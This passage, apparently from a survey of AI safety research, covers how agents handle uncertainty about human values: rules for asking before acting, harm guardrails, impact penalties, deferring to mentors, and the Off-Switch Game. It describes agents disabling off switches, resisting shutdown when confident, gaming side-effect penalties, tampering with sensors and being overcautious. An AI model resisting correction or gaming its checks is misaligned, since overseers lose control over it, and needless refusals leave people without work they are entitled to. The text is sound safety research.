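where $p$ runs over every set of preferences that fits what the person has said. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains an action, the agent takes it. If every $p$ allows some action but none is acceptable under all of them, the agent asks a question that would settle the matter. If the stated requirements rule out every action, such as when no flat meets both the budget and the commute limit, learning more about preferences can't help, and the agent proposes the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

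Clearing the building is acceptable only under $U_1$, and keeping it only under $U_2$, so the agent asks. This unanimity rule needs no units, reference point or probabilities, but the agent would still ask if the loss under $U_2$ were 0.01 instead of 40, or if $U_2$ had a probability of one in a billion. Designers can drop candidates below some probability, but then the decision depends on the prior again. The rule also depends on which candidates the designers include. If they considered flats, a park and a car park, but not preservation, the agent would find demolition acceptable under every candidate and start work without asking.

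Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks about choosing flats, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people. Each task had a twin with the same kind of uncertainty. One of the two had an acceptable action available despite the uncertainty, while the other required the agent to ask or propose a change. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks, and in both tasks of 85.6% of the pairs.

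Most of its mistakes were unnecessary questions or proposals. It made errors on 303 (14%) of the 2,160 tasks where it should have acted, compared with 18 (under 1%) of the other 2,160. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted. Agents in Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, more often acted when they should have held back. This could be because the task here made the missing information plain and offered asking as an option, whereas the agents with email and banking tools had to notice the problem themselves.

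The wording of the instructions also affected the models' decisions. In one comparison on 2,160 tasks, the researchers specified what an answer had to contain. In another version, they also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, which a model must work out to apply the agreement rule.

| Model | Correct decisions, original instructions | With explicit answer format | With format and evidence |
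|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |

These errors are mostly on the safe side, because an unnecessary question about a building wastes some time, while an unnecessary demolition can't be undone. They would matter more for an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a day, because its users may stop reading its questions.

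### Limiting the probability of harm

Another approach is to block any action that is too likely to cause harm, however useful it might be. But the probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is right, and the agent doesn't know which one is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories that includes the right one. Averaging the theories' predictions could let the wrong theories outweigh the right one. Using the highest predicted probability of harm would be safe, but it would block nearly every action, because at least one theory will usually predict harm.

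Their guardrail uses only the theories that are still plausible. It ranks theories from most to least probable given the evidence, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if any kept theory gives it a probability of harm above a set limit. In the building example, suppose that harm means clearing a building that people want to keep, so under $U_2$, demolition is certain to cause harm. The guardrail then blocks demolition as long as $U_2$ has a probability of at least $\alpha$.

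This protects people only if the true theory stays on the list, and misleading evidence could remove it. Bengio and colleagues use an earlier result to show that this is unlikely. If the true theory has prior $P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, its posterior never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, however much evidence arrives.

The reason is that the reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average. Suppose $U_2$ is right and starts at 0.1, so the reciprocal is 10. As before, somebody photographs the building on any given day with probability 0.6 if people care about it and 0.2 if they don't. A photographer raises the probability of $U_2$ to 0.25, which lowers the reciprocal to 4. A day without one lowers the probability to 1/19, which raises the reciprocal to 19. The average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 19 = 10, the same as at the start. Bengio and colleagues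 compare the reciprocal to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The price has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, because otherwise you could buy the share, wait for that rise and make money on average. So there is at most a 5% chance that the probability of $U_2$ will ever fall below a twentieth of 0.1, or 0.005.

It follows that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at every step and for every action,

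$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{I}^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

where $\mathcal{I}^\alpha$ is the list of plausible theories. With a prior of 0.1 on $U_2$ and $\delta$ at 5%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005, so the agent clears the building only once it is more than 99.5% sure of $U_1$. If $U_1$ is right, the absence of photographers brings it there in about ten days on average. This is a modest delay for a strong guarantee, but the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

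- The true theory must have a prior above zero, and the designers need to know roughly how far above zero in order to choose $\alpha$. If a simplicity prior gives it a weight of $2^{-1000}$, $\alpha$ has to be smaller still, and the list will include theories that object to almost any action.
- Each theory must give a probability of harm, so somebody has to define harm in a form that the theories can use. Bengio and colleagues leave this to future work.
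- The agent must calculate its posterior accurately and find the most alarming plausible theory, which may be infeasible for realistic sets of theories.

The bound also applies to only one action at a time. If each of 25 actions has an independent 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 93%.

A simpler version of the guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and blocks the action if that theory predicts too much harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that this eventually works for independent observations from a fixed distribution. But like Doob's theorem, their result doesn't bound how long this takes, so it offers no guarantee for an agent's first actions.

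Bengio and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated game with ten possible actions, whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values. An unusually high reward set off an explosion that ended the game. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions. The agent started with equal probabilities for 1,024 theories, so a 95% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, well within the range where the agent hardly acts. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might make the guardrail less overcautious.

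The guardrail does have an unusual strength against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor will record it. While the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so evidence can't distinguish them. An average over theories might give more weight to the second, under which disabling the sensor is harmless. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail probably takes both into account. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

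### Penalties for lost options

Impact penalties discourage an agent from closing off options, and using them doesn't require knowing which candidate utility function is right. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract such a penalty from the agent's task reward. They wanted an agent that would walk around a vase but still break eggs to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from breaking the eggs.

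Their penalty compares the current state, $s_t$, with a baseline state, $s'_t$, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr)$$

$R(x; s)$ is the reachability of state $s$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent can certainly reach $s$ and 0 if it can't, and designers can make it decrease as the number of steps needed grows. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. An earlier penalty measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases incurred the same penalty as breaking one.

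Suppose the site has ten possible future states, and the building is still standing in four of them. Clearing makes those four unreachable, which is a loss of 0.4. With $\beta = 20$, the penalty is 8, so an agent that expects to learn nothing clears the building only if $50p - 40 > 8$, or $p > 0.96$.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea with attainable utility preservation. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and the agent estimates how well it could do on each one after every action. If $Q_i(s, a)$ is the total reward it could get from $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the agent maximises

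$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ loosely represents how badly the designers may have specified the main reward, $R$. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from doing so.

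Turner and colleagues compared the two methods in five grid worlds.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
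| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed the vase test because its baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that world, so the agent collected its reward for rescuing it and then put it back on the conveyor belt to avoid further penalties. Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used this baseline and also penalized gains. Krakovna and colleagues later adopted a similar baseline, and their method then passed their own tests. In one of those tests, an agent with a poor baseline takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

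A cautious agent may do too little. When Turner and colleagues set $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and the agent could then earn no more auxiliary reward. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains as well as losses can make it harder for an agent to bring about changes people want.

### Auxiliary utilities as a prior

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary reward functions at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their grid worlds. They describe this as preserving the ability to pursue the right goal without knowing anything about that goal. But a penalty still requires a list of things the agent should remain able to do and a weight for each, which together are a prior over what people might want later.

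*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes the prior explicit by rewarding the agent for being able to complete a future task drawn uniformly from all possible goal states. An older method, which rewards the agent only for being able to restore its starting state, is the special case where restoring that state is the only possible future task. Relative reachability implies much the same uniform prior. Its penalty for clearing the building equals the expected loss if people will later want one of the ten states, each equally likely, and reaching that state is worth 20.

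This prior depends on how the designers describe the world. If they also distinguish three possible paint colours for the standing building, there are 18 states and clearing rules out 12 of them. The penalty rises from 8 to 13.3, which is more than the agent could gain by clearing, so it keeps the building whatever its prior on $U_1$.

The result is different with random reward functions. Suppose each one assigns every state a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent can move the site to the reachable state with the highest value and keep it there. The best of ten random values averages 10/11 and the best of six averages 6/7, so clearing reduces what the agent can attain by less than 6%. With $\lambda = 20$, the penalty is about 1.1, and the agent clears the building if $p$ is above 0.82. The random functions offer little protection because, under most of them, another state is nearly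 as good as the best one. If the designers replaced half of them with functions that give 1 if the building stands and 0 otherwise, the penalty would be about 11, and the agent would never clear the building.

Turner's results are therefore strongest for damage that interferes with almost every goal, such as getting stuck, and less reassuring about the loss of things people value for particular reasons, such as an old building or a box of photographs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights on states from human feedback, but designers then still face the problem of learning what people want.

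### The optimiser's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value is likely to have overrated that option, even if its estimates are unbiased. This is the optimiser's curse. Suppose the agent considers 100 plans for the site, all of which require clearing it. Their true values average −10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest estimate will be about 18 but the plan it belongs to will be worth about −4, so the agent demolishes the building for a plan that looks good mainly because of an estimation error.

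A correct prior removes the problem. An agent that knew the distribution of the true values would treat each estimate as noisy evidence and move it four fifths of the way back towards −10, which turns 18 into −4. The curse therefore affects agents that skip this correction, or whose prior overstates how common excellent plans are.

A more cautious rule scores each option by a lower bound,

$$\mu - k\sigma$$

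where $\mu$ is the estimate, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $k$ grows with the number of options. For 100 plans with normally distributed errors, $k$ should be about 2.5, since this is how far the largest error typically lies above the average. The best plan then scores 18 − 25 = −7, and the agent keeps the building. For a million options, $k$ is about 5.

If every plan is equally uncertain, the rule subtracts the same amount from all of them. This can lead the agent to leave the building alone, but it can't change which plan ranks first. When the uncertainties differ, the rule favours plans whose value is less uncertain. In the original choice between two candidate utility functions, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of clearing's value across $U_1$ and $U_2$. With $k = 1$, the threshold for clearing rises from 0.80 to 0.97. Rescaling all the utilities together doesn't change this threshold,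 but it does change the threshold under the variance penalty.

The reliability of a bound five standard deviations below the mean depends on how well the agent knows the probability of very rare errors. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the bound is too high. The rule can also reject a good plan merely because the agent compares it with many bad ones. A plan with an estimated value of 20 passes if it is one of two, where $k$ is about 0.6, but fails if it is one of 100.

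### Why no rule is safe for every utility function

Each of these rules works by taking some possibilities more seriously than others, and a theorem shows that this is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann report a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward function, and let $R$ be any function with values between −1 and 1. Then for every policy $\pi$,

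$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

So whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst that any policy could have.

The proof uses a reward function and its negative. Suppose the largest possible regret, $M$, occurs for reward function $R$ and policy $\pi'$, so that $M$ is the gap under $R$ between the best policy's total reward and that of $\pi'$. Any other policy $\pi$ has a total reward between these two. Its regret under $R$ is how far it falls below the best policy. Under $-R$ the order reverses, so its regret is at least the amount by which it beat $\pi'$ under $R$. These two amounts add up to $M$, so $\pi$ has a regret of at least $M/2$ under either $R$ or $-R$.

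If the agent can only clear or keep the building, either choice has the maximum regret under some reward function. Only tossing a fair coin achieves the theoretical minimum, and that is not a reasonable way to decide on a demolition. The theorem shows that a cautious rule can't protect people against every reward function, though it doesn't show that large regret is likely. The rule's protection has to come from assumptions about which reward functions are plausible or which outcome is safe.

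Many of these rules assume that doing nothing is safe. Suppose the old building will collapse this winter unless the agent repairs the roof. Compared with doing nothing, the repair is worth −2 under $U_1$, because it wastes money, and +35 under $U_2$. With a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$, the repair has an expected value of 1.7, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser repairs the roof. A worst-case planner with doing nothing as its baseline lets the building fall to avoid a possible loss of 2. Under an agreement rule, the agent asks, which helps only if somebody answers before winter. Attainable utility preservation penalises the repair, since saving the building changes what the agent will be able to do. Minimising the largest regret gives the right answer here, because doing nothing could lose 35.

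Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. An agent that judged its actions against a baseline of doing nothing would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of following the road would be better, but such baselines are hard to define for every task. On the podcast AXRP, Turner said that some environments offer no way to do nothing, such as one where every step closes off some of the agent's options. He expected impact penalties to have great difficulty when an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on what people really want.

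## Asking a mentor before acting

An agent can rely less on its designers' assumptions about what is safe if it can ask a mentor (a person or trusted policy) to choose an action in its place.

Ordinary learning theory gives little protection against irreversible mistakes. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of action and repeat what works. The usual guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks to zero, so an agent can make serious mistakes early on if it makes up for them later. To prove this, researchers typically assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state, or they reset it after each attempt. Other researchers compare the agent only with the best it could still do. That standard doesn't penalize an agent for having demolished a building by mistake, because nothing it does afterward could bring the building back.

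### The trap argument

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of two environments that each contain a trap. In the first, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action $a$, but if it ever takes action $b$, it receives 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't distinguish the environments before its first action, so every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of them. Algorithms that explore at random do especially badly, because they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

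The same argument applies to two mirror-image utility functions in a world the agent understands perfectly. Suppose that under function $A$, each year is worth 1 if the site of the old building is clear and 0 if the building is standing. Function $B$ swaps these values. Clearing the site is the trap, because nobody can rebuild. If nothing the agent observes depends on which function is right, it behaves the same way under both. Its regrets under the two functions then add up to a fixed total, as they do for a reward function and its negative. Over $T$ years that total is $T$, so at least one of the regrets is $T/2$ or more.

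### What an agent can safely learn alone

An agent without a mentor can still escape the trap if it can gather enough evidence before it commits. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) defines "commitment" as the first action that leaves no safe way to continue if some alternative hypothesis is true. Evidence from that action comes too late to justify it.

One of Saligrama's examples is a machine that may be healthy or worn. Running it harder earns more and reveals more about its condition, but if it is worn, this also uses up a fixed allowance for heat. The allowance therefore limits how much the agent can safely learn, however long it waits. If $I$ is the most information it can gather before committing, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\eta$ is the acceptable risk of damaging a worn machine, then the agent must hold back on a healthy machine with probability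 at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-I} - \eta$$

With $I = 1$ and a negligible $\eta$, this is about 18%. The limit disappears if the agent can repeat a safe and informative experiment. In another example, braking as hard as possible is such an experiment, and average regret shrinks to zero. Watching for people who photograph the old building also qualifies, but drilling test holes in its walls does not, because the walls can withstand only a limited number of holes.

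Doing nothing may also be a safe alternative. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. Acting is beneficial in a familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. If situations come from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm that explores only near the familiar situation has average regret that shrinks over time. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this. The proof again uses two reward functions, one under which acting always earns 1 and one under which it is disastrous.

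This result would extend to unknown utility only if the agent could observe a noisy measure of the true utility after acting and had an option that is safe under every plausible utility function. If a building's roof is failing, leaving the building alone may not be such an option.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent learn from a mentor instead of from its own mistakes. In each round $t$, the agent observes a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who takes the action $\pi^m(x_t)$. The payoff, $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, so the agent's regret is

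$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Because small risks add up over many rounds, Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. The model assumes what the researchers call local generalization:

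$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

This means the mentor's action for a situation $x$ is nearly as safe in a nearby situation $x'$. $L$ limits how fast the risk can grow with distance.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent relying only on local generalization must, in the worst case, either ask in a substantial share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Wrong actions have an average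 risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and that no small group of situations is too likely. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. For example, policies that clear every building below some age have a VC dimension of 1. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, is sufficient when an adversary picks each situation in response to what has happened so far.

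The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. To limit the risk from each mistake, it also checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar situation, and asks before acting if not.

As the number of rounds grows, the risk per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes rises. If one number describes each situation and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds allow about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of about 1%. They also allow about 100,000 questions to the mentor.

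### When actions change what comes next

In this model, regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world that is never reset and where its actions can permanently change later situations. Regret then compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would have kept the building and the agent clears it in the first year, the agent's regret includes the loss in every later year.

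The proof splits this regret into two parts by considering what the mentor would earn in the situations the agent reaches. The first part is the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and the second is the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the situations reached. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every allowed payoff function is also about as likely as the mentor to reach any given set of situations, which bounds the first part. The limit on the number of mistakes bounds the second.

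The resulting bounds on regret and on questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps if $n$ is 1, but 534,000 if $n$ is 10. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, observe the whole state of the world and know the class that contains the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

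The result applies to unknown utility functions more directly than any other here. The agent never uses the rewards, so they don't affect its behaviour, and the bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. Whichever candidate utility function is right, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. The agent needs no prior over utility functions because it relies on a class of possible mentor policies instead. But designers can still leave the mentor's actual policy out of that class, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

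Local generalization is also a substantial assumption about values. Suppose two old buildings look almost identical to the agent, but the mentor would demolish one and keep the other because a famous composer was born there. An agent that applied the mentor's answer about the first building to the second would demolish both. To prevent this, the agent's measure of similarity has to include each building's history.

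### Outperforming the mentor

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap, but it only has to take the best action with some small minimum probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the mentor acts instead.

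Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret shrinks to zero as its planning horizon grows, while the number of times it defers to the mentor grows only as the fourth root of the horizon. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the agent defers about ten times as often in total. The bounds get worse quickly as the list of hypotheses grows.

The prior still matters because the agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the designers give a prior of 0.5% to $U_2$, under which people want to keep the building. The agent drops $U_2$ before asking anyone, and then clears the building. This doesn't happen in Kosoy's theorem because all hypotheses start with equal probability and the threshold is set low enough.

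The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward function. If it doesn't, each hypothesis can include a utility function, and the mentor's choices become evidence about which utility function is right. The safety check still works, since it depends only on what the mentor would do. But the agent may never see a reward that shows which safe action is best, so it also has to ask the mentor whenever every action's expected loss is too high. If the mentor knows the true utility function and makes mistakes less often the more they matter, the agent can then learn what to do.

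### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with worst-case planning. Their agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its probabilities and picks the most probable world-models, in order, until together they have more than a share $\beta$ of the probability. This set is $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.
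2. It finds the policy with the best worst case across the set:

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is right.

3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

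As a rough illustration, take the building with a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$, under which people want it cleared. With utilities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, clearing is worth 1 under $U_1$ and 0 under $U_2$, and keeping is worth 0.8 under both. If $\beta$ is 0.85, the set contains only $U_1$, and the agent's own policy is to clear the building. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the set contains both candidates, and the agent's own policy is to keep the building. Suppose the agent also believes the mentor would clear the building, and the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent then has a 9% chance of asking at each step when $\beta$ is 0.95.

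Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. These results hold only in the limit and give no timetable, but the safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. It concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the demolition of an old building. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own is at least

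$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model, $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of another model, $\mu_E$, divided by that of $\mu$. The two models are identical until $E$ happens, after which $\mu_E$ predicts a reward of zero forever. No evidence from before $E$ can therefore change the odds between them. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ probably stays in the agent's set, which makes the worst-case value of causing $E$ zero. The agent then finds something better to do or lets the mentor act.

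This is the same construction as the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which kept AIXI in one room forever. Here it protects people, and the mentor does the exploring that AIXI did not. Designers don't need to define $E$ or even think of it. They only need a set of world-models large enough to include $\mu_E$, which is possible if a program can recognise $E$ within the set's limits on computing time and memory.

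### Safety against usefulness

Under the theorem, the lower the prior on the true world-model, the closer $\beta$ must be to 1 for a given guarantee. Suppose the true world-model has a prior of 1%, and $c_E$ is 0.001. For a 95% guarantee, $1 - \beta$ can be at most 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999995. A simplicity prior that gives the true world-model a weight of $2^{-1000}$ would require a $\beta$ almost indistinguishable from 1.

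Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raises the probability of the true model to 50%, $1 - \beta$ can be 50 times as large. The mentor's actions don't improve $c_E$, because these safe actions can't distinguish $\mu$ from $\mu_E$.

With a simplicity prior, $c_E$ is usually smaller for events that take longer to describe. Once the mentor has cleared one old building, "clearing an old building" has a precedent, but "clearing the building where the composer was born" still does not. Because the second event is more complicated, the agent needs a higher $\beta$ to avoid it with the same confidence.

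The guarantee also applies to good events, so a very pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cure a disease. Cohen and Hutter still expect pessimistic agents to outperform some human mentors. They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and that people often miss such patterns. They also prove that the agent outperforms its mentor in a toy case where the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time. For a rich set of world-models, however, nobody can compute the agent's probabilities in practice.

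The safety theorem still holds when the utility function is unknown if each hypothesis pairs a world-model with a candidate utility function. The utility functions must also share the same bounds, and the prior must include a copy of the true hypothesis, altered to give the lowest possible utility to everything after $E$. A short list of candidates would usually omit such a copy.

The performance results depend on the agent seeing its rewards. The agent keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about whether people value a building from watching the mentor spare it. If the agent can't see the true utility, some wrong utility functions may keep their odds forever, and it might never stop asking the mentor. Designers could have the agent treat the mentor's choices as evidence of what people want, but they would have to assume something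 about how well the mentor pursues those wants.

### What the mentor must be like

When an agent faces a single irreversible decision, asking the mentor means letting the mentor decide. The theorems matter when the agent faces many decisions and the mentor can't make them all.

| Method | How good the mentor must be | What lets the agent act alone later |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Safe and effective, since the agent only approaches the mentor's level | Similar situations call for similar actions, and the mentor's policy is in a known, learnable class |
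| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list contains the true description of the world and the mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter | Does not cause the events that people fear | The agent gives the true world and the mentor's policy positive probability |

Asking an unreliable mentor can be worse than not asking. Suppose the building agent has a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$ and a mentor who chooses correctly with probability $c$, whichever candidate is right. Asking is worth $0.9 \times c \times 10 - 0.1 \times (1-c) \times 40$, or $13c - 4$. Clearing the building at once is worth 5, so asking is better only if $c$ is above about 0.69. With a less reliable mentor, the agent could satisfy Plaut and colleagues' guarantee and still do worse than if it had acted on its prior. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI in high-stakes applications where no mentor is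 almost always safe.

All three methods assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. Liaw and Plaut point out that mentors may be too expensive for large numbers of AI systems, or unavailable at first.

The mentor must also know what to do in every situation the agent reaches, including ones no person has faced before, but choosing an action is easier than judging a plan that only the agent could have devised. Cohen and Hutter note that people might not recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. Asking the mentor to approve the agent's plans would therefore be less safe than asking what the mentor would do.

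## Whether uncertainty makes an agent accept shutdown

Asking a mentor only works if the agent accepts the mentor's decision, and an agent might also resist being switched off. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal after people switch it off. A value learner might accept shutdown, because it can treat the decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan is wrong.

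### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with a robot that is considering a plan. The plan's utility, $U_a$, is known to the person but not to the robot. The robot has three options:

- It can carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth $U_a$.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth $U_a$, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
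- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then at least as good as the other options, and strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{E[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\,P(U_a > 0),\; E[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\,P(U_a < 0)\bigr\}$$

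For the agent with the old building and a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$, demolishing the building at once has an expected value of 5. Letting an infallible person decide has an expected value of 9, because she allows the demolition if $U_1$ is right and stops it if $U_2$ is. The difference of 4 comes from the 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 40.

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever candidate is right. Deferring to her is then worth $9 - 13e$, the same as asking an unreliable mentor, so the agent defers only if $e$ is below about 0.31. This threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident in $U_1$.

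| Prior on $U_1$ | Clearing at once | Deferring to an infallible person | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |
| 1 ($U_2$ missing) | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Bayes' rule explains these limits. If the person errs with probability $e$, an order to stop multiplies the odds on $U_2$ by $(1-e)/e$. The agent prefers to keep the building once the probability of $U_2$ is above 20%. When $e$ is 10%, an order raises that probability from 10% to 50% for an agent with a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$, so the agent obeys. For an agent with a prior of 0.99, the same order raises it from 1% to only about 8%. This agent concludes that the person has probably made a mistake, so it has no reason to give her the chance to stop it.

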